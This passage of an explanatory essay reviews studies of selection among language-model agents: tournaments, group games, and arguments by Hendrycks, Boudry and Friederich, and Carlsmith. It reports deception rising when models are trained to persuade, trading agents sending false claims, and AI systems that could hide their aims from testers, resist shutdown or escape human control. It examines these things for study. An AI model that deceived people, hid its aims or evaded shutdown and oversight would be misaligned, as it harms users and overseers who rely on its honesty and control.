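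The starting mixture mattered most for ChatGPT-4o with the default prompt, and the published payoffs explain why. In the population with eight aggressive agents, an aggressive agent earns an average of 1.81 points per round from each of the seven others like it, 2.09 from each cooperative agent and 2.26 from each neutral one, for a total of 21.37. The total is 21.38 for a cooperative agent and 21.37 for a neutral one, so no disposition starts with an advantage. Aggression took over in 66 per cent of runs, almost exactly its share of the starting population.

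With Claude's default strategies, an aggressive agent totals 16.6, a cooperative one 20.2 and a neutral one 20.7. Aggressive agents won only 36 per cent of those runs. Both models received the same instruction, so the difference comes from the strategies they wrote in response.

When ChatGPT-4o was asked to critique and refine its aggressive strategies, they became more cooperative and earned 2.57 points per round against cooperative ones, up from 2.09. Willis and colleagues see a danger in this because better aggressive strategies are more likely to survive. That worry is reasonable, but the refined strategies also did less damage. Two aggressive agents playing each other earned 2.20 points each per round, up from 1.81, so a population taken over by aggressive agents would also have been better off after refinement.

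### Does noise favour aggression?

Noise raised the aggressive share in eleven of the twelve comparisons in the table. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive agents hide. Without noise, an opponent that breaks a run of cooperation must have done so deliberately, but with noise it may have made a mistake, so there is less reason to retaliate.

An explanation that fits these numbers at least as well is that noise makes the dispositions score more alike, so luck decides more of the runs and the results move towards 33 and 67 per cent. With noise, for example, Claude's refined cooperative strategies earned only 0.03 points per round more than its refined aggressive ones against each of the three kinds of opponent. From an equal start, aggression took over in 37 per cent of runs, cooperation in 34 per cent and neutrality in 29 per cent, which is about what three identical types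 would produce. None of the twelve noisy results is above the luck baseline by more than sampling error.

If noise gives aggression an advantage, a larger population would make aggression more likely to win, but if noise mainly weakens selection, a larger population would reveal whatever small advantage the cooperative strategies still have.

### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using 500 runs per condition instead of 100. A second paper, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), did the same for four Chinese models. The table shows the aggressive disposition's share of takeovers with the default prompt. Its first column of figures shows how often each model's aggressive strategies cooperated with its cooperative ones when there was no noise.

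| Model | Aggressive strategies cooperated | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.5% | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.1% | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
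| Qwen3-Max | 0.0% | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.3% | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.0% | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |

Without noise, aggression did worse than chance for all eight models. The other two prompt styles changed this in only one case, GLM-5.1 with the prose prompt, which reached 70 per cent from an aggressive majority. The original finding therefore holds up well for this game and procedure.

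The experiment measures how well a model's aggressive strategies do against its own other strategies, so a low aggressive share does not mean that the model is peaceful. Qwen3-Max had the lowest share, 1 per cent, because its aggressive strategies never cooperated. They scored about 1 point per round, while its cooperative strategies scored 3 against each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, 14 per cent, and its aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones in 63 per cent of moves. A model whose aggressive strategies are subtle, or barely aggressive at all, will therefore look more dangerous by this measure than one that can only write crude ones.

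The noisy results are harder to explain by luck alone than those for the older models. Aggressive strategies from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max took over in 42 and 44 per cent of runs from an equal start. With 500 runs, that is well above the 33 per cent expected from luck, so aggression seems to have had a real advantage in these cases. The models wrote new strategies for the noisy game, so the noisy and noise-free games differ in their entrants as well as in noise. The models knew about the noise when they wrote these strategies, unlike the people who wrote the programs for Axelrod's second tournament, which was later re-run with noise. This knowledge did not rescue cooperation.

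Zúñiga Bolívar concludes from the differences among the Chinese models that the laboratory, rather than the country, determines how cooperative a model's strategies are. Four of the six pairs of laboratories differed by more than chance would explain. But the study tested only one model from each laboratory, so the differences could be between individual models instead. The two Google models in the earlier paper differed more than any two of the Chinese ones, ending up at 2 and 14 per cent.

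Rankings of companies also change from one game to another. Zúñiga Bolívar compares the results with *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), in which agents passed their strategies on to later generations. Those agents played the donor game, where an agent can give something up to benefit another and may consider the other's reputation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. In the newer prisoner's dilemma study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models. Either the models or the game could explain the reversal. A useful strategy can also survive and spread in the donor-game study, while agents in the prisoner's dilemma study inherit only a word such as "cooperative" and draw new strategies.

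### Who translates the strategies?

A strategy written in prose has to be translated into code before it can compete, and different translators may code an unclear phrase differently. In the first follow-up, each company's model translated its own strategies, so a model that wrote good strategies but bad code would have looked like a bad strategist. For the Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar had GPT-5.4 Mini translate all the strategies.

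Willis and colleagues state that ChatGPT-4o translated the strategies of both their models, so the original experiment already used a single translator. *Not a Monolith* presents the single translator as a correction to that experiment, but the problem began with the first follow-up, whose comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet changes the translator as well as the model. With the default prompt and no noise, aggression rarely won for either model from an equal start (2 and 4 per cent of runs). From an aggressive majority, it won in 12 per cent of runs for the newer model and 36 per cent for the older one. The new translator may account for some of that gap.

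To test the translator's influence, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 retranslate 8 of the 75 strategies in each set and reran the equal-start populations. The main measure, the number of cases out of 12 in which the cooperative disposition took over more often than either of the others, rose from 6 to 9. The figure for Western models was 9 when the Chinese study appeared, but was later corrected to 10 because two of the Western sets had contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75.

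These counts are less informative than they sound. All five cases that changed were close contests between the cooperative and neutral dispositions, which often behave identically. For Kimi K2.5 with the default prompt, each took over in 49 per cent of runs before the retranslation, and the figures were 52 and 47 per cent afterwards. Repeating the runs with the same translator could easily produce a difference that small, so counting each such case as a win or a loss mostly reflects chance.

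The aggressive share is a better measure, and it never changed by more than 4 percentage points. This is reassuring, but the test replaced only about a tenth of the strategies. DeepSeek V4 Pro's aggressive share rose from 9 to 13 per cent, which is close to the most that chance would explain, and retranslating all the strategies might have changed it more.

### Larger groups

The studies so far mostly support the view that cooperation survives competition among language-model agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Models again wrote strategies on request, but the strategies played in groups of 4 or 64, for 20 rounds by default.

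In the public goods game, each player can keep 1 point or contribute it. The contributions are doubled and shared equally among everyone. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute also keeps 1 point. In the common resource game, players harvest from a stock that regrows. If everyone shows restraint, each earns 2 points per round indefinitely. If everyone takes as much as possible, each earns 4 points in the first round and nothing afterwards.

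The simulation had 512 users, each with one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and a disposition. The dispositions were four prosocial words, such as "altruistic", and four selfish ones, such as "opportunistic". Users who saw others earning more tended to copy their choices. The table gives the final population's welfare on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

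| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish dispositions took over in the large groups. When Willis and colleagues had each agent play sixteen games per generation instead of four, welfare hardly changed, and prosocial dispositions made up 10, 9 and 20 per cent of the final population in the three games, compared with 40, 19 and 54 per cent in small groups.

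The strength of selection made less difference to the results for large groups. When users responded less to differences in earnings (β = 0.25 instead of 1), prosocial dispositions kept between 23 and 36 per cent of the population. At β = 4, they fell to between 3 and 6 per cent. Welfare stayed below 27 per cent in every large-group game at both settings.

In small groups playing the common resource game, raising β from 0.25 to 4 cut the prosocial share from 61 to 12 per cent, but welfare rose from 83 to 94 per cent. At β = 4, 87 per cent of users had chosen Gemini with a selfish disposition, and Gemini's selfish strategies managed the resource well in groups of four. Someone who looked only at the disposition labels would have concluded that the population had become worse.

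Prosocial words in the prompt were also an unreliable guide to the strategies. In the common resource game, the strategies that all three models wrote for "collective" resembled their selfish strategies more than their other prosocial ones. Knowing how a prompted disposition affects behavior therefore requires examining what the strategies written under it do.

Willis and colleagues published an earlier version of the study in February 2026, with six models, two dispositions ("exploitative" and "collective") and a different update rule. In groups of 64, welfare was again low, at 12, 20 and 5 per cent. In groups of four it was 20, 52 and 73 per cent, and welfare in the public goods game more than tripled between the versions. The result for large groups therefore looks fairly robust to changes in design, while the result for small groups depends heavily on the entrants and the rules.

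The earlier version also showed how selection can favour a model that is bad for everyone. When playing among themselves in the public goods game, DeepSeek R1's exploitative strategies cooperated enough to achieve good welfare, while Claude Haiku 4.5's defected and got the worst possible result. When strategies competed in a population, Claude's exploitative strategies were the most common at the end of all 100 runs of that game, for both group sizes. They earned more than the cooperative players in the groups they joined, regardless of their effect on the group.

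Some failures came from mistaken assumptions about the other players rather than from selfishness. In the collective risk game, GPT-5 Mini's strategies often relied on players taking turns to contribute, for example with even-numbered players contributing in even rounds. The instructions had ruled out any such arrangement, and the other players knew nothing about it. These strategies then defected to punish the others for missing their turns.

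### Why similar methods gave opposite verdicts

Zúñiga Bolívar noticed the conflict between the two kinds of study and suggested that the update rule or the population size might explain it. The later experiment helps narrow this down, because it kept the update rule the same and the population at 512. Increasing the group size from 4 to 64 was enough to reduce welfare in the common resource game from 91 to 15 per cent.

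Part of the reason is that each player's choice matters less in a larger group. A player who contributes a point to the public good gets half a point back in a group of four, but only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, contributing benefits the contributor only when it tips the group over the threshold. If each of the others contributes with a probability of one-half, this happens 37.5 per cent of the time in a group of four and about 10 per cent in a group of 64. In the common resource game, a single greedy player among restrained ones doubles its catch, which shrinks the next round's stock by 16 per cent in a group of four and by less than 1 per cent in a group of 64.

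Retaliation also works less well in groups. With two players, defecting in reply to a defection hurts only the player who defected. In a group, it also hurts those who cooperated, and they may retaliate in turn. Players in the later version could see how many others had cooperated but not which ones. This can't fully explain why large groups did badly, because they also did badly in the February version, where players could see what each of the others had done but could only punish the whole group.

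Willis and colleagues doubled the contributions to the public good at both group sizes. If they had multiplied them by 32 in the larger groups, each contributor would have got half a point back, as in the groups of four, and would have had the same incentive to withhold. Their result therefore applies to situations where one participant's effect shrinks as the group grows. Many shared resources are like this, but some public goods become more valuable when more people can use them.

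The two-player studies differ from the group games, even the small ones, in other ways too. The two-player matches lasted 1,000 rounds, so a pair had far more time to recover from a bad start. Two of the three dispositions in those studies behaved cooperatively, compared with four of the eight words in the group games. Each two-player population contained strategies from only one model, so one model's aggressive strategies could never exploit a weaker model's cooperative ones. In the group games, users could switch models, and selection could favor whichever combination of model and disposition best exploited the rest.

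The studies also measured success differently. In the two-player studies, aggression taking over in only 14 per cent of runs counts as a good result, because luck alone would give 33 per cent. The group studies measure the population's welfare, which can be low even when prosocial dispositions keep a fair share of the population.

No experiment has yet changed these features one at a time between the two-player and four-player games. Running the newer strategies in pairs, with the same 512 users and the same update rule, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the game itself. Until then, the two verdicts are best read as applying to different situations. An assistant that negotiates repeatedly with one supplier can stop cooperating if the supplier cheats. Willis and colleagues give the example of hundreds of assistants sharing a service that slows down under heavy use. Those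 assistants have no comparable way to respond to one that takes too much.

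## Do simulated pressures resemble the ones acting on real AI systems?

In the simulations so far, researchers wrote the rules that decided which agents multiplied, but nobody writes such rules for commercial AI systems. Companies train, test and sell models, customers keep or drop them, and rivals copy whatever seems to have worked. Each step is a selection pressure because it makes some traits more common than others. But the steps favour different traits, and none closely resembles cloning the top scorer in a game.

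### What selects AI systems now

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two levels of selection. It compares training a model to the development of a single organism. The choices of developers, consumers and regulators are more like evolution, because they determine which models people keep using, copy or ban. The table divides this second level into three processes.

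| Process | What varies | What the next version inherits | What counts as fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's parameters, or the answers it samples | The adjusted parameters | Low error or high reward on the training objective |
| Developers' tests | Candidate versions of a model | Parameters, data and methods from the version they keep | Scores on tests of ability and safety |
| Buyers' and users' choices | Products on the market | Whatever the company reuses in a successor | Sales and use |
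| Copying between companies | Designs and training methods | The copied idea, without the rest of the system | Apparent success |

Hammond and colleagues regard training as the most salient of these pressures for today's most powerful systems. The main training method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the model's error, then makes those changes. Unlike the Moran process, it doesn't require a population or the death of any agent.

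The other three processes involve competing systems, but success and failure have different consequences than they do in the simulations. In a Moran process, an agent with more copies has more chances to leave descendants. A commercial model can run as millions of identical copies and still leave no descendants if its developer builds the next model differently. A strategy that scores badly in a simulation dies out, whereas a developer whose model is rude to customers can retrain it to be polite and keep everything else.

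When AI companies copy each other, they can separate traits that a simulated agent would pass on together. If one company finds a training method that makes models better at programming, its rivals can adopt the method without adopting the dispositions of that company's models.

One feature of the simulations that does carry over is selection by relative performance. Hammond and colleagues warn that it could favour aggression, spite and deception, because one agent's loss becomes another's gain. In the ten-round example, scoring by the difference in points favoured Always Defect for the same reason. Companies competing for market share gain only when others lose, but companies in a growing market can all gain customers.

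### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that these pressures will probably produce selfish AI systems. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will differ from one another, because users need different things from them.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers modify, copy or imitate what already exists.
3. Some systems will spread more than others.
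4. Any population that meets these three conditions undergoes natural selection.
5. Competition between companies and between states will be strong enough for selection to outweigh developers' safety efforts.
6. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
7. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

The first three steps are conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated. They are easy to accept because ordinary software already meets them. The argument depends on steps 5 and 6.

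Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless will often count. This broad definition makes step 6 easier to defend but the conclusion less alarming, because a spreadsheet program that replaced bookkeepers would also count as selfish.

Hendrycks therefore needs further reasons to expect deception, power-seeking or resistance to being switched off, and he gives several. A system that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. People adopt systems that appear useful, and graders reward answers they believe are true, which may be false. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law also has more options than one told not to break it, so it should do better whenever undetected lawbreaking helps.

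Having more options can be a disadvantage when others know about them, which weakens this last reason. A supplier may refuse to deal with an agent it knows might cheat. The outcome depends on what others can see about an agent, as it did with the loyalists who could recognise one another.

For step 5, Hendrycks cites the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep-learning systems that later replaced such programs are more capable but much harder to understand. This history is fair evidence that developers will give up a safety property to gain performance, though a system can be opaque without being selfish.

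One of his own examples suggests that competition can also favour the user. He uses web browsers to show that evolution happens outside biology. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had the advantage of a monopoly, but it got a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure, and people abandoned it for browsers that served them better.

### Selection and alteration

Hendrycks also points out that the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes in a population, makes no reference to biology. In words, the equation is:

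change in average trait = (covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness) + (average of fitness × change from parent to offspring ÷ average fitness)

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term is the effect of anything that makes successors differ from their parents.

Suppose three chatbots score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for honesty, an average of 0.5. Customers like flattery, so the three leave one, two and three successors respectively. If every successor is an exact copy, the six successors average 0.4. In the equation, the covariance is −0.2 and the average fitness is 2, so the first term is −0.1. If the developers instead train every successor to be 0.15 more honest than its parent, the second term is +0.15 and average honesty rises to 0.55, even though the less honest chatbots still leave more successors.

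The equation holds for any population and any trait, so it cannot predict that selfishness will spread. That depends on whether selfish systems leave more successors and how much developers change each successor. Hendrycks and his critics disagree about both.

### Natural selection or breeding?

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became docile. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by that standard, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

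Boudry and Friederich correctly argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but then draws a conclusion that holds only when no intelligent agent does the selecting. In terms of the Price equation, developers can influence both which systems leave successors and how those successors differ from their parents.

Their argument is only partly reassuring, because the traits selected under domestication depend on what the breeders want, and those traits can be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

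Competition might also force developers to select for traits that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive markets. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. These cases show that competition can reward safety when customers, regulators and courts punish failures. But some AI failures are harder to notice than a plane crash, because a customer may be pleased with a flattering answer and never learn that it was wrong. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in many more ways than a nuclear reactor, and that engineers understand AI less well.

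Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on the limits of breeding: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." They consider an AI system that understands what its testers want and hides its real aims, and reply that such a system must already be selfish, so selection has not explained how it became selfish. This is a sound objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary explanation, but it is less reassuring to developers. A harmful trait could arise in some other way, such as through training on human writing, and the system would still pass tests that failed to detect it.

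Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour AI systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off, but only if the systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and to compete for computing power and money. Such systems would have gone feral, like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own, and Boudry and Friederich consider this prospect a grave danger.

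AI systems could also escape human control gradually. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AI systems already do a substantial and growing share of the work of designing their successors, while people will, at least initially, decide which lineages get computing resources. People would then give up some control over variation but keep control over selection, which Boudry and Friederich consider more important.

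If people lost that control as well, the effects might take a long time to appear. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how fast selection moves a population towards the type that grows best. This is slow when that type starts out rare or has only a small advantage, so the alignment people observe early on may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains.

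### Can good values copy a winning strategy?

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a future in which AI systems do exactly what they are meant to do, but serve different values and compete for resources over a very long time. He asks whether good values would lose.

Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is one reason to think that competition would not favor some values over others. Someone who wants to create happiness and someone who wants to make paperclips can gather resources in exactly the same way, and differ only in how they use them at the end. If the paperclip maker finds a better way to compete, the other can copy it, so neither set of values has an advantage and each side should be able to keep its share of resources.

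Carlsmith lists several ways that good values could put an agent at a disadvantage against its rivals. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal. They may have to protect fragile human beings, or spend time reflecting while their rivals act. They may also work to ensure that their successors share their values, when others don't care. He worries most about what he calls locust-like values, which favour consuming resources and expanding as fast as possible for their own sake. An agent with these values might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something could not copy that strategy without giving up what they wanted.

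Even a small handicap matters if it never goes away. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and grow at the same rate, except that one gives up 1 per cent of its resources every year to protect people. After 100 years, that group has 27 per cent of their combined resources, and after 500 years it has less than 1 per cent. If it gave up 1 per cent only once, it would keep almost half indefinitely.

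Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. An agreement could help in those contests because all sides would prefer to stop, but locust-like agents would not want to stop. The remaining option is to prevent anyone from creating such agents or letting them grow powerful, and Carlsmith finds the amount of control this might require frightening too.

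How much good values would lose also depends on whether slower-growing agents can defend what they have. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and estimates that doing nothing about locusts would therefore lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. Both figures are guesses. Carlsmith also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

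### Following a value through training

Some recent experiments come closer to how developers produce models. *Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a five-week project that trained small language models to favour risky gambles, or to describe their own coding habits as insecure, and then tracked these tendencies over further rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge, usually another model, picked the two it preferred, and the model that wrote them was trained on them. In evolutionary terms, the differences among the six answers were the variation, training was the inheritance, and the judge's preference determined fitness.

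In each round, the project measured spread, which is the standard deviation of the trait across the six answers, and agreement, which is the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences. Multiplying them gives a forecast of how far the chosen answers will differ on the trait from the average of all six. For example, if spread is 0.3 and agreement is 0.5, the chosen answers should score about 0.15 higher. This is the selection term of the Price equation, apart from a factor for how strict the judge is. That factor is close to 1 when the judge keeps two of the six answers.

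Measurements from the first round predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat because the values moved so far, and over a single round the advantage was much smaller (0.081 against 0.128). Still, it is impressive that two numbers from the first round predicted most of what followed.

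Even so, in one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, the trait rose in some and fell in others because the judge's agreement with it drifted as the answers changed.

Changing the judge could also reverse the result. One run had almost reached the top of the risk scale, but it came back down when the model judge was replaced with a rule that always selected the least risky answer. That was a single experiment, but it supports Boudry and Friederich's view that the selector's preferences matter most. The models were small, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the project measured only what they chose or said about themselves.

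### When a test misses the harm

In *Value Dynamics*, the judge could see the trait it was selecting. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies what happens when tests are only a partial guide to what matters. Its simulated models hold collections of beliefs. Each belief has a score on an alignment test and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief that scores well but does harm counts as deceptive. Models with higher test scores leave more copies, and true value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the test score.

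Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

where ρ is the correlation between test score and true value. With no correlation, a quarter of the beliefs are deceptive. At a correlation of 0.8, about a tenth are.

Eicher ran the simplest version 50 times at each correlation. With no correlation, deceptive beliefs rose from a quarter of all beliefs to an average of 34.7 per cent in the final population. Selection had removed many low-scoring beliefs, but it could not separate harmful beliefs from good ones among those that scored well. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs survived.

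Final test scores averaged between 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of correlations, while average true value rose from −0.03 with no correlation to 0.40 with a perfect one. A developer who looked only at test scores could not have told whether selection was producing good models or just models that passed the test.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, one of which was designed to score well but do harm. When that cluster supplied only 10 per cent of the beliefs, 31.8 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. These percentages are not fully comparable. The second counts every harmful belief with a good score, including those from the other two clusters, so some of the difference existed before selection began.

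Eicher also tried to reduce deception in a more complicated version. Updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help on its own, and average true value fell by 0.060. Steadily improving how well the test tracked true value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but average test scores fell too. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points, raised true value and left test scores about the same.

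Eicher concludes that no single change is enough and regards the lower test scores as an economic cost. They would be a cost to a company that markets its models on their scores, but the public has less reason to mind, because the old scores partly rewarded harmful beliefs. In the simulation, harm also never leads anyone to stop using a model, though that response might limit deception in practice.

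### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two messages, and the model being trained learned from the winner. In text feedback, the training method that generally won more often, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

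The table shows the results of text feedback. The first column of figures shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, where 50 per cent means no improvement. The other two columns show how often another model, GPT-4o, found misrepresentation in the sales pitches or disinformation in the other messages.

| Task and model | Wins after training | Deception before | Deception after |
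|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's summary sounds more dramatic. For example, it reports that a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, but this means that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. It also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4 points.

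Several of the increases are small enough to be due to chance. The test set had 1,024 products, so if Llama wrote one pitch for each, the number of pitches with misrepresentations rose from about 23 to about 27. The overall pattern is better evidence than any single figure. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in two models, and nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell even though the model became more popular.

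The models also became more persuasive to real people. In 925 comparisons, people chose which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and they picked the trained Llama's 56.2 per cent of the time. Deception can't explain most of this success. Even if every additional misleading pitch that GPT-4o found had turned a 50 per cent chance of winning into a certain win, Llama would have gained less than 0.2 percentage points, compared with its total gain of 5.9. For Qwen on social media, the same calculation gives at most 1.6 points out of 7.5.

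Most of the added deception therefore looks like a side effect of learning to persuade. Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for traits that change together because they share an underlying mechanism. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) looked for such traits by giving language-model agents the variation, inheritance and unequal success that Lewontin's conditions require. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The researchers chose part of the design to bring out this effect, so the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it would in a real market.

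### What has the market rewarded?

There is some evidence that people's approval can reward an undesirable trait in real assistants. Eicher cites Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that assistants trained on human feedback tend to favor answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. The raters were judging answers, not choosing products, but customers who like agreement might choose products the same way.

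Harmful behaviour can also appear without any selection for it. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that 12.6 per cent of 2,583 emails between trading agents were misaligned, mostly because they made false claims. Agents sent more of these emails when they were low on stock or had just received a misaligned email, and fewer later in a run. A model's capability did not predict how often it sent them. If that holds in real markets, choosing the most capable model will not by itself get buyers a more honest one.

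We can't tell from sales figures alone which dispositions customers reward. Customers weigh a model's abilities, price, speed and manner together, so a dishonest model may sell well because it is cheap or good at programming. To isolate the effect of honesty, a company would have to offer customers versions that differed in little else and see which they kept using.

Customers' preferences may also change. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who are willing to cooperate if they expect others to do the same. Moral AI makes cooperation credible, so these people cooperate where they would otherwise have defected. In the model, this puts them at a material disadvantage, and selection starts to work against the preferences that made them want moral AI.

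## What can a designer learn from such a simulation, and how should it be checked?

Simulated selection only partly resembles the pressures on real AI systems, so the winner of a simulation is not a forecast of which systems will spread. Designers can still use simulations for other purposes, some of which need much less evidence. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that stronger claims need stronger checks. Suggesting a hypothesis takes modest checks, offering an explanation takes more, and giving policy advice takes the most. The table applies this idea to five things a designer might want from a simulation.

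| Use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Showing that an outcome is possible | One run that others can repeat |
| Explaining a mechanism | The effect disappears without its supposed cause, and rival explanations fail |
| Finding weaknesses before release | The actual system, and opponents that try to make it fail |
| Comparing institutions | The same agents under each set of rules, and a ranking that holds when the agents change |
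| Predicting which values will prevail | Realistic entrants, fitness and inheritance, and situations where the values lead to different actions |

Explaining an outcome is harder than producing it, because different causes can lead to the same pattern. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, mention Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods divide because residents dislike living near the other group. Discrimination in mortgage lending can also divide them, so the model alone cannot explain why a real city is segregated.

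For AI developers, the best use of these simulations may be finding weaknesses before release. A developer testing its own agent is studying that agent directly, so the common objection that language models are poor substitutes for people doesn't apply. A single failure can be enough to act on. In the group games, GPT-5 Mini's strategies punished other players for missing turns that nobody had agreed to take. A developer could fix that without knowing which disposition would win a tournament. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because the test may have left out the opponent that would have caused one.

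The developer also has to test the agent exactly as customers will use it. Ye and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, then had it play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. They wrote this description as prose, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. The agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A test that laid out the prompt differently from the finished product could therefore miss a serious fault, or find one that customers would never encounter.

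A designer who compares institutions, such as a market with and without public reviews, has to consider that agents will adapt to whichever rules the designer chooses. Predicting which values will prevail is harder still, because the simulation would have to include agents that nobody has built yet, and success and inheritance would have to work as they do in the real world. None of the simulations so far meets these conditions.

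### Environments or values?

These requirements suggest that designers can learn more about which environments sustain good conduct than about which values to install. A tournament win shows only how one entrant performed in one pool of competitors. But the finding that games must last long enough for retaliation to matter applies to any strategy that relies on retaliation, and designers can measure how long real interactions last.

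Follow-up work on Axelrod's tournaments supports this view. In *Twenty Years on*, Hoffmann (2000) reviewed studies that varied seven of Axelrod's assumptions, including the players' memory and how they meet. Cooperation evolved in many circumstances, but the successful strategies were often conditional cooperators other than Tit for Tat. Hoffmann concludes that Axelrod's contribution was to identify the factors that make cooperation possible.

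The designer of a marketplace could control several of these factors. Letting players refuse partners helps cooperators, because they can avoid defectors. Penalizing complicated strategies hurts cooperators, because reciprocating is more complicated than always defecting. Contests that eliminate the loser of each match also hurt them, because a player like Tit for Tat never beats its opponent.

An agent's environment does not determine its conduct by itself. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, put nine language models on the same network with the same payoffs, and the models cooperated at markedly different rates. A rule that works for one model may therefore fail for another. Also, developers often control their own agent but not the environment it will enter.

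This is a good reason to test an institution with several kinds of agent, but it does not show that we can use a tournament to choose an agent's values. All nine models had the same goal, to earn as much of the experiment's currency as possible, and the experiment did not select among them. A developer who cannot change the environment can still simulate it to see how an agent behaves there, and judge that behaviour by some standard other than the agent's score.

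### Survival and worth

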